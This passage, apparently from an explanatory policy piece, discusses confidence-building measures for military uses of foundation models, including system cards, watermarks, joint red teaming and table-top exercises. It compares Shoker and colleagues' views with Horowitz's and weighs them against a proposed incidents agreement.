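- "system cards" and similar documents, in which a developer describes a model's abilities, risks and tests
- watermarks and other ways of showing where a piece of content came from
- joint "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave
- table-top exercises, in which participants play through an imaginary crisis
- sharing data sets and tests

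Several of these measures have counterparts in the 2021 proposals. A system card makes testing more open, and a watermark shows that a machine produced something, much as a light would show that a boat is autonomous. Watermarks could matter in a crisis if someone circulated a fake video of a president ordering an attack.

Shoker and colleagues gave two main reasons for applying confidence-building measures to foundation models. The Geneva talks covered weapons, so they left out models that could influence a conflict without being weapons. Developers also often discover what a model can do only after training it, so measures that states and companies can revise seemed more suitable than a fixed treaty.

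They were more hopeful than Horowitz about sharing safety research with rivals because they saw safety and performance as separate lines of work. For example, a company can publish its methods for making a model refuse to explain how to build a bomb without giving away the model's knowledge of nuclear physics. This separation works well for preventing misuse, but it helps less when an army uses a model to plan operations. The main safety problem there is that the model makes mistakes, and fixing them also makes it a better planner.

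Private companies develop most foundation models, so they could adopt many of the measures without waiting for governments. OpenAI had already published a system card for GPT-4 by the time of the proceedings. But a company can describe only its model, and a rival government would also want to know what an army has connected it to and who checks its output. The main advantage of the proposed incidents agreement is that other countries can watch the behavior it covers, such as that of a patrol boat. They can't watch how a planning staff uses a foundation model.
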